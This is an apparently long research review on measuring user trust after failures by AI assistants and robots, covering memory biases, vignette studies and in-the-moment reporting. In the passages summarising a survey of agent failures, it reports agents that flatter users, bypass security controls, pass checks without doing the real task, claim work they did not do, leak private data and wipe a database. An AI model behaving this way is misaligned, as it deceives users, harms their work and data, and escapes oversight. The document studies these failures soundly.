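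### Remembering an attitude

A user can remember a failure in detail and still be wrong about how much she trusted the assistant afterwards. In *Belief and Feeling*, Robinson and Clore (2002) explain how this happens with emotions. They distinguish an emotion, which belongs to a particular moment and setting, from beliefs about emotion, which are general. According to Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt in *Recalling Experiences*, Robinson and Clore's model predicts that people can report a feeling directly while they are having it, rely on their memory of the event soon afterwards, and rely more on their beliefs about such situations or about themselves when they look back over a long period.

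A cook whose assistant never started her timer could report her irritation on the spot. The next morning she might picture the kitchen and remember being annoyed. If asked six months later how much she trusted the assistant that spring, she may answer from a belief, such as that these devices never understand her. Robinson and Barrett (2009), in *Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion*, note that general beliefs about oneself can also shape such reports. For example, Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt cite studies in which people high in neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotion) remembered extra negative feeling.

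The model fits trust less well, because trust is an attitude and already contains beliefs. Even the cook's rating on the spot would reflect her years with the assistant. The larger risk may be that her present attitude replaces the earlier one in memory. The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people reconstruct their past by starting from the present and adjusting for how much they think has changed.

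A simple version of this idea, without the adjustment, looks like this:

recalled trust = *w* × (trust then) + (1 − *w*) × (trust now)

Here *w* is the weight of the original attitude. Suppose *w* is 0.5, and a programmer's trust in a coding agent fell from 80 to 40 when it deleted a file. If her trust is now 70, she will recall 75 before the deletion and 55 after it, a drop of 20 points instead of 40. If it is now 30, she will recall 55 and 35, again a drop of 20. Her present trust adds the same amount to both memories, so the recalled drop is always *w* times the real one.

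This would be a serious problem for comparing failures of different ages. If *w* were 0.8 for a failure last week and 0.4 for one last year, two failures that each lowered trust by 40 points would appear to have lowered it by 32 and 16. These weights are invented, but there is some evidence that current feelings influence memory. Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt cite two studies in which people's memories of their relationship resembled how they felt about it when asked.

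Adjusting for change can introduce its own errors. In other studies they discuss, people overestimated how much their relationship had improved and remembered its earlier quality as lower than they had rated it at the time. Someone who has used an assistant for a year might likewise report a recovery in trust that never happened. Another study they cite found that people also overestimate how unpleasant an experience was if they expect to repeat it. Employees who have to keep using a tool that fails might therefore remember its failures as worse than they were.

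### The peak-end rule

Even a user who remembers every moment accurately has to combine those moments into one answer. According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues developed the rule in the early 1990s, partly through the ice-water experiment that Wirtz and colleagues cited. In one trial, participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. The longer trial involved more pain in total, yet about two thirds of participants chose to repeat it rather than the shorter one.

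In a related experiment, Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people short pleasant and unpleasant films and had them report their feelings continuously. People's strongest and final feelings predicted their overall ratings well, while the length of the film made little difference, an effect the researchers called duration neglect.

The table applies the rule to three invented sets of trust ratings. For trust after failures, the most intense moment is the lowest rating.

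| Five trust ratings | Average of all five | Average of worst and last |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 20, 80, 80 | 68 | 50 |
| 80, 80, 80, 80, 20 | 68 | 20 |
| 80, 20, 20, 20, 80 | 44 | 50 |

One bad day lowers the average equally whether it comes in the middle or at the end, but someone whose memory follows the rule will remember the late failure as far worse. She will also remember three bad days in the middle the same way as one.

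Unlike an ice-water trial, most people's use of an AI assistant is ongoing, so the last rating is whichever one came before the researcher's question. A user could give very different answers on Thursday and Friday if the assistant failed in between. Researchers who ask for an overall judgement should therefore also ask how long ago the last failure was.

The rule also came from short, unbroken experiences. Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt note that it seems to work less well for whole days, which mix many events and emotions. They tested longer periods in two studies of people in couples, with 130 and 510 participants. For two weeks in one study and four in the other, participants answered questions five times a day, such as how annoyed they were with their partner at that moment. At the end they rated the whole period from memory.

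Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt then checked which summary of the momentary ratings best matched the remembered rating. They compared several, including the average, the median, unusually high and low ratings, and the ratings from the first week, the last week and the last day. The average matched best, but only slightly better than some of the others. Using an AI assistant for weeks is more like spending weeks in a relationship than a minute in cold water, so the peak-end rule may overstate how much the latest failure distorts a general memory of trust.

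Participants remembered more annoyance than they had reported at the time, which made their remembered satisfaction too low overall. The size of this error depended most on how satisfied they were with the relationship when they looked back. Comparisons between people can still be accurate despite such an error. If three users' average trust was really 50, 60 and 70 and they recall 45, 55 and 65, every answer is too low but the order and the gaps are right. Psychologists call the shared error "mean-level bias" and the agreement in order and spacing "tracking accuracy". A meta-analysis that Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt discuss found solid tracking accuracy across several kinds of judgement about relationships. Participants in their own study answered the same questions five times a day, which probably helped them remember the period better than usual.

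### Six robot videos in three orders

Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues ran the closest test of these ideas for a machine's failures in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence* (2024). They made six videos of a robot arm whose task was to deliver the parts for a small flat-pack table. It delivered all the parts in two videos, some in two, and none in two. They recruited 54 people online, excluded one who failed the attention checks, and showed everyone the six videos in one of three orders.

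In the rising order, the two failures came before the two successes, and the falling order was the reverse. In the third order, the robot succeeded, failed twice and then succeeded again. After each video, participants rated how competently the robot had performed that task. After the last video, they played a short memory-matching game, meant to separate the videos from the final questions, and then rated the robot's competence and their trust in it.

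The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The first two columns show answers to almost the same question, asked about one video and then about the robot's tasks as a whole. The trust column combines four questions.

| Order of the videos | Competence, average of the six ratings | Competence, rated at the end | Trust, rated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures first | 3.46 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
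| Failures in the middle | 3.73 | 3.56 | 3.65 |
| Failures last | 3.61 | 2.18 | 2.59 |

The ratings given between videos did not differ significantly. At the end, people who had just watched two failures rated the robot's competence 1.43 points lower than the average of their own six ratings, while the other groups' final ratings stayed close to their averages. People who had just seen the failures also trusted the robot about a point less than the other groups did (p = 0.027 and 0.032). Putting the failures first instead of in the middle made no significant difference, so Luebbers and colleagues found a recency effect but no sign that first impressions mattered.

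Participants who saw the failures last gave a rating of 2.18, which lies between the values given by a plain average and the peak-end rule. If a success scores 7, a partial success 4 and a failure 1, the plain average is 4 in every order. The peak-end rule, which averages the worst and last ratings, also gives 4 when the robot ends with a success, but gives 1 when it ends with a failure. The ending therefore strongly affected these participants' ratings but did not cancel out the earlier successes.

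Luebbers and colleagues interpret this as a memory bias, because the robot did the same work in every order. That conclusion is doubtful for trust, because one of the trust questions was whether the robot "will perform its tasks successfully", and the order of events is relevant to that prediction. A car that started every morning last week but not yesterday or today is less likely to start tomorrow than one that failed last week but has started since. Participants may have trusted the declining robot less because they reasonably suspected a fault.

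The competence ratings are better evidence of bias, because participants rated whether the robot *was* competent at completing its tasks, and its record was equally good in all three groups. Some people may still have rated what the robot could do now. Others may have remembered all six videos perfectly but given the last two more weight. Asking participants to list the failed deliveries would have helped to show whether they had forgotten the successes or discounted them.

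The falling order also combines a bad ending with a steady decline. The rising and middle orders both end in success and produced almost identical trust, which suggests that the ending matters more than the trend. A group that saw mixed results and then a failure would test this directly. In Freel and colleagues' experiment with image labels, trust was also lowest when a single severe mistake came last, even though no decline came before it.

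Both experiments measured trust within minutes of the last event. In the robot study, the memory game was the only delay, so the result can't show what people would remember a month later. The recency effect might fade as people forget the order of the videos, or last if they had settled on the belief that the robot was useless. Luebbers and colleagues did not ask about trust between videos, so their comparison of immediate and later ratings covers only competence.

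They advise researchers to continue an experiment for a while after a failure, as some doctors do with painful procedures so that patients remember them more favourably. They also suggest taking ratings throughout and averaging them. The average gives a fairer account of the robot's past performance, but it can hide useful information such as a decline. For example, the declining robot's average of 3.6 describes its six deliveries well, but because it doesn't show that the robot was getting worse, it is a poor guide to whether the robot will manage the seventh.

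### Trust during a robot's run and after it

Asking about trust throughout a task would show whether a later rating misses something. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues did this with people who operated a robot remotely, in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013). Holly Yanco, one of the researchers, and colleagues describe the method in a chapter of *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Mittu, Sofge and colleagues, 2016). The robot drove around boxes in a hallway, and labels on the boxes showed participants which way it should go. Participants could let the robot drive itself or share control. They believed it was reading barcodes on the boxes, but the researchers had programmed its route, including wrong turns during an unreliable stretch of about a third of the run.

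Participants reported every 25 seconds whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. The researchers plotted the answers over time and used the area under the curve as their measure of live trust. Participants also completed standard trust questionnaires after each run. Live trust fell after early unreliability, but the questionnaires did not show this drop. Yanco and colleagues also report that early failures slowed the recovery of trust for the rest of the run.

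This looks like evidence of faulty memory, but the two measures would differ even if participants remembered everything. In this invented example, trust starts at 0 and moves by at most one point at each of nine prompts:

- **Early failures:** 0, −1, −2, −3, −3, −3, −2, −1, 0
- **Late failures:** 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −2, −3

The trust lost over the run adds up to 15 points for the early failures and 6 for the late ones, so the early failures look worse by the area under the curve. A trust questionnaire at the end of the run would show no loss after the early failures and a 3-point loss after the late ones. Both measures are correct, but the area also reflects how long trust stayed low, while the questionnaire records only where it ended up. To test memory, researchers would have to ask participants to draw the curve from memory, then compare the drawings with the live answers.

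The study was also small. Yanco reports in *Designing Robots for Humans* that 12 people used the basic version and 16 used versions that also displayed the robot's confidence. Their average ages were 37 and 22, so differences between the groups may not come from the display alone. The masking is still a practical problem for a researcher who asks about trust once a month. A user who lost trust in the first week and regained it by the fourth will give the same answer as someone whose assistant never failed.

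### What people say about AI use and what records show

Comparing what people report about their AI use with records of that use can show which parts are easy to report, although the comparisons discussed here did not count failures. For *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Voncken (2025) collected 93 survey responses and 24 donated ChatGPT histories. Voncken compared the histories with the answers of 24 of the respondents, but did not link any person's answers to their own history.

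The survey and the histories gave fairly similar figures for the amount of use. Sessions on a typical day and minutes per session were similar, and the survey group reported only about 2.5 more sessions a week. The two sources differed on what people typed. Survey respondents were 54 percentage points more likely to describe their prompts as paragraph-length, while one-line prompts were 42 points more common in the histories. The histories also covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two in the survey, with coding and translation especially common.

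Voncken concludes that surveys easily miss short, repetitive or technical exchanges. Some of the gap could come from differences between the two groups, because nobody's answers were linked to their chat history. A chat history may also cover a long period and include an occasional translation that the user would not call a main use. But if people do overlook short exchanges, they probably also overlook the failures in them, such as having to repeat a one-line request.

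That could make their estimate of the failure *rate* either too high or too low. Suppose someone sends 40 long prompts, three of which fail, and 60 short ones. If she forgets the short ones, she will recall a failure rate of 7.5% (3 out of 40). The true rate is 9% if six short prompts failed, but 4% if only one did. A researcher therefore can't correct her estimate without knowing how often the forgotten exchanges failed.

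In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had cut their time by 20% (Dubach, 2026). Before the trial they had expected a 24% cut, so working with AI barely changed their view.

Beliefs about AI may have filled in for memory here, as Robinson and Clore's model would predict. But the developers could have remembered every minute and still made the same mistake, because they never saw how long the task would have taken without AI. Someone asked how much an AI's failures have set her back has the same problem, because she can't observe the week she would have had if it had worked. Researchers will get better answers by asking what happened, such as whether she had to redo something and how long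 that took, and estimating the overall effect themselves.

METR's follow-up shows that measurements can become unreliable too. It began in August 2025 with newer tools, and Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* gives the results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and new recruits were an estimated 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower).

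METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the real speed-up was probably larger than measured, because some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks. METR (2026) also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. Tasks also became harder to time once developers ran several AI agents at once.

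Because of these problems, the follow-up can't show whether developers now judge their own speed more accurately. Recall has one advantage over such a trial, since nobody has to give up AI to answer questions about past failures. But working with several agents could make those answers less reliable. A developer may remember finding something broken on Tuesday without knowing which agent broke it or when.

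### What recall can estimate

Recall can establish that a kind of failure happens and give a minimum for how many people have experienced it. If 40 of 100 users describe a serious loss of work that meets a clear definition, the true number is at least 40, since others may have forgotten theirs. Misdating doesn't matter if the question covers any time in the past. Such accounts can be accurate even when incomplete, as in Stragà and colleagues' film study. Self-reports should also give a reasonable idea of how much people use AI and, over a few weeks, which users trusted it more than others.

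Recall is a poor way to count brief or silent failures, because the share that people notice and remember differs by kind of failure. It also can't establish how far trust fell or how quickly it recovered. Measuring either requires knowing the user's attitude at two or more past times, and her present attitude may have changed her memory of each. Cues make it easier to remember the event, as in Mittal and colleagues' study of AI-agent users, but they don't restore the attitude she had at the time.

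Researchers could correct some remembered counts by keeping logs for a small part of the sample. In the voice assistant example, suppose logs and prompt questions from 30 users showed that people notice 60% of ignored requests and remember 20% of those they notice. If another 500 similar users reported an average of 12 ignored requests each, researchers could divide 12 by 0.6 and then by 0.2 to estimate 100 per person. The estimate would be sensitive to errors in these rates. If people actually remembered 15%, it would be 133. Researchers could make a similar correction for trust only if they also recorded it at the time.

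## Whether a written scenario can stand in for a real failure

Participants who read a scenario don't have to remember when a failure happened or how much they trusted the system that day, so scenarios avoid many of the problems with memory. But a scenario can still remind some participants of a failure they experienced. If participants read about an AI agent that deletes the wrong files and rate how serious the failure is, those who remember a similar incident may rate that incident, while those who have to imagine one may rate the failure in the story.

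Mittal and colleagues used scenarios for both jobs in their study of AI agents and recorded which one each scenario did for each reader.

### Recalling and recognising agent failures

To build a list of possible failures, the team first collected 163,487 posts by 82,951 users of eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and sorted the failures they found into 23 categories. They counted only problems with how an agent carried out its task, such as acting without permission or reporting work it had not done. Being unable to solve a coding problem did not count. A classifier built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts. In the largest group, 29% of the failures, agents wasted time or money or stopped too early. In another 27%, agents ignored instructions or plans, though that share fell from 31% to 21% over the 18 months.

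In July and August 2026, 73 people completed a survey. Nearly all used agents often, and most worked in software engineering or research. They first recalled a time when they had used an agent and said whether anything had gone wrong. Each person then saw five of the 23 categories, chosen at random. Each category had a name, a definition and a story of about 150 words, which GPT-5.1 had written from real Reddit posts. Participants said whether they had experienced this type of failure and, if so, described the latest occasion. They also rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they were to delegate similar tasks again.

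In answer to the first question, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure that fitted the researchers' definition, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Once participants had read the scenarios, at least one person recognised every category. Mittal and colleagues then compared how often people had recalled each category with how many said they had experienced it. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when they are opposite, was −0.06. The order on Reddit was no better a guide (0.03), as some of the categories show:

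| What the agent does | Share of failures on Reddit | Raters who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Flatters or apologises too much | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Sounds more certain than it should | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Runs on without making progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Bypasses a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Passes a check without doing the real task | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
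| Exposes private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

No participant had mentioned flattery before reading about it. Mittal and colleagues conclude that unprompted recall is not a reliable measure of how common failures are, because people forget many kinds of failure until something reminds them.

### How much people had really forgotten

The conclusion is plausible, but 14 categories out of 23 is weak evidence for it. The survey asked about one occasion, so someone who remembered ten kinds of failure would probably describe only one. If 36 answers fell evenly and at random across the categories, they would cover about 18 of them:

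23 × (1 − (22/23)³⁶) ≈ 18

Some failures are also more common or memorable than others, which lowers the number further. If the 36 answers had followed the same distribution as the Reddit reports, they would have covered about 14 categories, which is what the survey found.

The wording of the question may explain some of the 37 people who described no qualifying failure. A participant who thought of yesterday's successful task could truthfully say that nothing had gone wrong. The classifier may also have missed some failures. The researchers had used the same classifier on Reddit posts, where it found only 66% of the failures that human readers found, and 95% of the failures it reported were correct. At those rates, 36 detected failures would correspond to about 52 real ones (36 × 0.95 ÷ 0.66). This estimate is rough because short survey answers may be easier or harder to classify than posts.

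The correlation of −0.06 is similarly uncertain. With 23 categories, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.46 to 0.36. Both sets of figures are also noisy. The 36 answers average fewer than two per category, and a share based on 16 raters can have a standard error of more than 12 percentage points. Noise pulls a correlation towards zero, so recall and experience could be moderately related and still give this result.

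The absence of flattery is more striking, but chance could explain that as well. Participants had experienced about half of the categories they rated, which suggests that a typical person had experienced nearly 12 of the 23. If each of the 36 had picked one of their own failures at random, two or three would have mentioned flattery, and there would be about an 8% chance that nobody did. With 23 categories, one gap like this is not surprising. People may also have remembered the flattery but not considered it a failure, because an agent can apologise too much and still finish the job.

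Recognition is itself a form of memory and can produce false positives. A participant may read that agents sometimes sound too certain, feel sure that this must have happened to her, and say yes without remembering a case. The share who say yes depends on three things:

share who say yes = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Here *p* is the share of people who have experienced the failure, *s* is the share of those people who recognise it, and *f* is the share of everyone else who wrongly say yes. If *s* is 90% and *f* is 10%, a failure that 80% of people have experienced will appear to have affected 74%, but one that 5% have experienced will appear to have affected 14%. False positives matter most for rare failures. Mittal and colleagues asked everyone who said yes to describe the latest occasion, which probably discouraged careless answers. Researchers can also check such descriptions against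 the definition.

The survey could also undercount some failures. People may never find out that an agent has sent their data to a stranger, so the share of raters who reported a leak, one in 14, could be far too low. Participants more often reported experiencing the categories of failure that raters found easier to notice (a rank correlation of 0.46), and Mittal and colleagues suggest that visibility may be the reason.

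This affects another of the study's conclusions, that research neglects the failures people meet most. The team searched for benchmarks, survey papers, workshops and other signs of an established research field on each category, and found 214. Only 20 concerned agents working on a user's behalf. Categories with more developed research tended to be ones that fewer participants had experienced (a correlation of −0.46, p = 0.03). For example, information leaks have an established field, while the team found only three papers on preventing agents from running on without progress. But if leaks mostly go unnoticed, they are more common than the survey indicates, and the mismatch is smaller.

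### Why experienced failures seemed less serious

Participants gave 365 ratings. In 187 cases they had experienced the failure, in 114 they had not but could imagine it happening in their work, and in 64 they did not think it would happen.

People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less severe and 0.48 points easier to notice than those who only found it plausible, and were 0.87 points more willing to delegate similar tasks again. Compared with people who thought the failure would not happen to them, they rated it 0.84 points less severe and were 0.98 points more willing to delegate.

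People who had experienced this type of failure rated how serious their own latest case had been, while everyone else rated how serious it would be if it happened to them. The two groups were rating different events, so their ratings don't show that people overreact to imagined failures.

The real cases may have been milder. In one scenario about an agent departing from its agreed plan, the agent wipes an app's live database. A reader who has never seen an agent depart from a plan may have this disaster in mind when giving a rating, while a reader who has may be thinking of a skipped test. Mild failures are probably more frequent than disasters, so the latest case is likely to be mild. The statistical model allows for differences between the 23 categories, but it can't allow for those between cases within a category.

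Users may also learn to cope with failures. People with experience more often proposed giving the agent clearer instructions or checking its work by hand, while those imagining the failure more often proposed restricting what the agent could do. One participant had discarded an agent's unwanted changes, redone the fix by hand and started reviewing every change before accepting it. This person rated the failure as only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. Someone without such a routine might correctly predict her reaction to a first failure of this kind but not to later ones.

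A third possibility is that the survey missed people who had quit. Suppose 100 people experience the same failure. Seventy keep using agents and rate their willingness to delegate at 4, while 30 give up and would have rated it at 1. The average for all 100 is 3.1, but a survey of current users would give 4.0. Quitting at that rate could by itself produce the whole difference in willingness, even if people who imagined the failure had predicted the true average exactly.

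The survey missed people who had quit using their agents, but their absence probably explains only some of the difference in willingness. To explain all of it, many people would have had to quit. Baughan and colleagues' interviewees seldom abandoned their voice assistants, and mostly just stopped using them for the task that had gone wrong. People who reacted to an agent in the same way would still have qualified for this survey.

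Causation could also run the other way, because people who don't mind failures may delegate more and so experience more of them. Mittal and colleagues' model gives each participant their own baseline, but this only partly solves the problem unless the model also separates differences between people from variation within each person.

The simplest explanation is that the real cases were milder, since this follows from how the survey asked its questions. Researchers could test it by asking people who had experienced a failure to rate both their own case and the written story. If they rated the story as severely as everyone else did but their own case less severely, their cases were probably milder. If they also rated the story less severely than others did, either experience changed their judgement or they were more tolerant from the start.

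### Learning about a risk by reading or by experience

Mittal and colleagues compare their result with the description-experience gap, which Ralph Hertwig and Ido Erev reviewed in 2009. In experiments with gambles, people tend to give a rare outcome more weight when they read its probability than when they learn about it by trying the gamble repeatedly. One reason is that people who try a gamble only a few times often never see the rare outcome. For example, if an agent has a 5% chance of damaging a file on each task, someone who gives it ten tasks has about a 60% chance of seeing no damage (0.95¹⁰).

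This helps explain why a user whose agent has always worked might worry less than someone who reads about its failure rate. It explains the survey results less well, because everyone in the experienced group had experienced the failure at least once. The scenarios also gave no probabilities, and the severity question was about how bad a failure would be, not how likely it was.

The gap could still affect willingness to delegate. A vivid story about a wiped database might make a reader think such failures are common, while a user who has seen one in 500 tasks knows how rare it was. A survey could check this by asking both groups how many of their next 100 tasks they expect to fail this way.

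Reading about a system's accuracy at least tends to change reliance in the same direction as experiencing it. Jones and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on a system's advice when researchers described the system as more accurate, and another in which people relied more on systems they had observed to be more accurate.

### Hypothetical choices and real votes

A scenario also asks for a decision without consequences. Someone can say she would never let an agent touch her files again, but she won't have to do the work herself next week as a result. Researchers call the resulting gap between stated and actual choices hypothetical bias. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) gives two well-known examples. Surveys overestimate turnout in national elections, and people's answers about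 what they would pay for public goods are often a poor guide to what they would really pay.

One study compared hypothetical decisions with real ones in unusual detail. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual foreign residents should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant and voted in secret. In 2014, the researchers recruited 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities and asked them to accept or reject invented applicants. The descriptions gave the same kinds of information as the leaflets, including age, education, language skills and country of origin. The main analysis included only people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums.

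Applicants' country of origin had the largest effect in the real votes. Voters were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. The researchers estimated 21 such effects and checked how closely each survey format reproduced them. The table shows each format's errors in percentage points and the share of respondents who accepted every applicant they saw.

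| How respondents saw the applicants | Average error | Largest error | Accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two side by side in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two in short paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One in a short paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |

A single short paragraph is the usual form of a vignette and was also the format most like the leaflets. But it did not reproduce the main finding, because none of its estimated effects of origin differed significantly from zero. Hainmueller and colleagues think that people who saw two applicants made more effort. They spent about 60% longer on the task and were less likely to accept everyone. When a respondent accepts everyone, every characteristic looks unimportant.

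Even the best format predicted that voters would reject only 21% of the real applicants, when they had rejected 37%. The survey could therefore show which characteristics mattered and by how much, but not how many applicants would get citizenship.

The choice of respondents also made a large difference. In another format, respondents had to choose one of two applicants, and the average error was 4 points. When students and staff at a university in Zurich did the same task, the average error was 7 points and the largest was 28. The university group showed no bias against applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia.

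People may read written scenarios carelessly, which is a reason for researchers studying AI failures to recruit people who use the system in question, show them two failures side by side, and look for respondents who give every failure the same rating. The respondents in Baughan and colleagues' survey had all used a voice assistant, but they read each scenario separately, which may have encouraged less careful reading.

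The Swiss voters also learned about the applicants by reading, so the study compared hypothetical and real decisions that both relied on written descriptions. It could not test whether reading about an event is like living through it. Yamamoto told MIT News that real decisions have components that surveys lack, and several are present when an assistant has just ruined a user's dinner. The paper also warns that such surveys may do worse on other subjects, and a comparison with real hiring decisions did find a poor match.

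### Following a robot that has already failed

A series of experiments at the Georgia Institute of Technology came closer to a real failure. Participants saw a robot guide them badly and then had to decide whether to follow it again.

Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, ran two of these experiments online. Participants found their way out of a virtual maze twice and could choose a robot guide each time. In the first experiment, they believed they could earn up to $1 per maze by getting out quickly. Among those whose robot was slow or stopped in the wrong place, 42 of 60 chose it again, although only 24 said they trusted it. Some did so out of curiosity, and others thought a poor guide was better than none. Among those whose robot had guided them well, 25 of 30 chose it again, a rate that was not significantly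 different.

The second experiment replaced the money with an imaginary emergency. Participants were told to act as they would in a real one, and a countdown showed how long they had to "survive". This time only about half chose the robot again after it had failed, compared with 29 of 30 after it had guided them well. Stated trust fell by about half after a failure in both experiments, but reliance fell significantly only in the second. A researcher who had run only the first experiment might have concluded that a failure hardly affects what people do.

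In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had a robot lead participants to a meeting room in a virtual office, either directly or after a pointless loop through another room. The screen then told participants that they heard a fire alarm and had to get out quickly to survive. They had 30 seconds to do so. Of the participants whose robot had taken the direct route, 71% followed it to an exit, compared with 24% of those whose robot had taken the detour.

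For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), the same team staged an emergency in a real building, which Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes. The volunteers, mostly students, did not know the study's true purpose. A robot controlled by a hidden researcher led them to a conference room, in some cases after entering the wrong room and driving in circles. While they were inside with the door shut, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

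All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it go wrong, whom the team had expected to ignore it. Robinette told R&D World that 42 people took part in total, of whom 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. The five who did not follow it must therefore have been among the 16 in the smaller follow-up studies, which tried other failures. In some of these studies an experimenter had told participants that the robot was broken, and in others the robot pointed them towards a dark room.

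In the virtual fire, by contrast, all 13 people followed the robot after it had failed. That result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 75%, but not with 24%.

The volunteers may have trusted the robot less after its failure but followed it anyway because the smoke gave them little time to think. Everyone whose robot had guided them well also followed it, so the experiment couldn't show whether trust differed between the groups. The researchers suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure. Some volunteers may also have assumed that a university would not let a robot lead them into danger. The virtual experiments had used online workers instead of students, which may also help explain why their results were different.

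Participants in the virtual experiments watched the robot take the detour, and only the fire was described in a sentence on a screen, so these weren't written scenarios in the usual sense either. The comparison with the staged fire is therefore better evidence about imagined danger than about imagined failure. It is most relevant to vignettes with high stakes, such as a missed reminder to take a heart tablet, because readers know that nobody will come to harm.

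In the virtual office, the effect of an apology or promise also depended on when the robot made it. Participants were not significantly more likely to follow the robot later if it apologised or promised to do better right after the detour, but if it did so during the fire, they followed it about as often as they followed the robot that had made no detour. Telling them that its exit was closer also worked, even though the marked exit was about the same distance away. A vignette that ends with the failure leaves out whatever the system does when the user next has to decide whether to rely on it.

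### When scenarios put failures in the right order

These studies do not provide a single figure for correcting the results of scenarios. People who imagined an agent's failure were less willing to delegate again than people who had experienced one, and people in a virtual fire were less willing to follow a faulty robot than people surrounded by smoke. In both cases, the imagined situation produced the stronger reaction. The Swiss respondents reacted less strongly than real voters had, rejecting fewer applicants.

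A designer who wants to know which failure to fix first may need only the order. Scenarios preserve it if they distort every failure in the same way:

drop in the scenario = *c* + *k* × (real drop)

If *c* is 4 and *k* is 1.5 for every failure, real drops in trust of 5, 10 and 15 points become 11.5, 19 and 26.5. All three are much too high, but they are in the right order. The order can change if *c* or *k* differs between failures.

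Trust lost after a written scenario may differ from trust lost after a real failure, partly because readers notice every failure and users do not. Suppose readers lose 20 points of trust in an agent that silently skips a test and 12 points in one that keeps asking for permission. If real users notice 30% of the skipped tests and all of the permission requests, and otherwise react as the readers do, they lose an average of 6 points over skipped tests and 12 over permission requests. The scenarios would then wrongly suggest that skipped tests reduce trust more among all users.

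Such reversals may be common with AI agents. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, the categories with the highest severity ratings tended to be those people expected to be hardest to notice (a correlation of −0.61). But people may discover a skipped test later, when it has caused more damage and reduces trust more.

The mix of readers can also affect how failures rank by severity. Of the people who rated agents that give way to the user, 88% had experienced that failure, compared with 7% of those who rated leaks of private information. People with experience gave severity ratings 0.60 points lower on average, so this difference alone could make leaks look about half a point more serious (0.81 × 0.60). That could swap neighbouring categories but not the extremes, because bypassing a security control averaged 4.24 and giving a false account of the available tools averaged 1.83. Researchers can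 avoid the problem by asking everyone to rate the same written event and comparing readers who have and have not experienced something like it.

Researchers can use failure injection to test directly whether scenarios rank failures in the same order as real experience does. If they plan to inject four types of failure, they could first describe each one in a scenario and have a separate group of similar users rate them. Two random orders of four failures match exactly only one time in 24, so a perfect match would be encouraging. A mismatch would be harder to interpret if the failures had similar effects. In the field experiment outlined earlier, with 40 users and four types of failure, the difference between two types had a standard error of about 2 points, so failures whose true effects differed by only a point or two could easily change places by chance.

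## Whether measuring in the moment changes or misses the experience

To check hypothetical scenarios against planted failures, researchers need accurate ratings from people whose assistant has just failed, but these are hard to get. A user who expects questions about failures may start looking for them, and she may ignore the questions when she is angriest. She can't report a failure she didn't notice, and she may drop out of the study once she stops using the assistant.

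### Whether prompts make people look for failures

Someone who gets six messages a day asking whether her assistant has done anything wrong may well start checking its work. She then finds mistakes she would otherwise have missed, and trusts the assistant less partly because she is in a study. Psychologists call this reactivity, a change in behaviour or judgement caused by measurement.

A single questionnaire can change respondents' trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are false but plausible statements by a language model. Among those who used such models, 31% reported a significant loss of trust, 20% a minor one and 49% none. But the questionnaire included an example of a hallucination, and two respondents who had not known about the problem probably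 lost trust only when they saw it. One wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". The other had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and wondered whether to stop using it altogether.

Ryser and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may partly reflect "reactive awareness induced by the study". They mention two affected participants only as examples, so the total number affected is unknown. If it was only two, the effect hardly matters, because 31% of the 187 users is about 58 people. Trust ratings taken before and after participants received the example would have settled the question. Event-contingent reporting carries the same risk, since participants need a definition and examples before they can report failures. Researchers should record trust before giving these instructions, or the effect of the instructions will look like the effect of the first failures.

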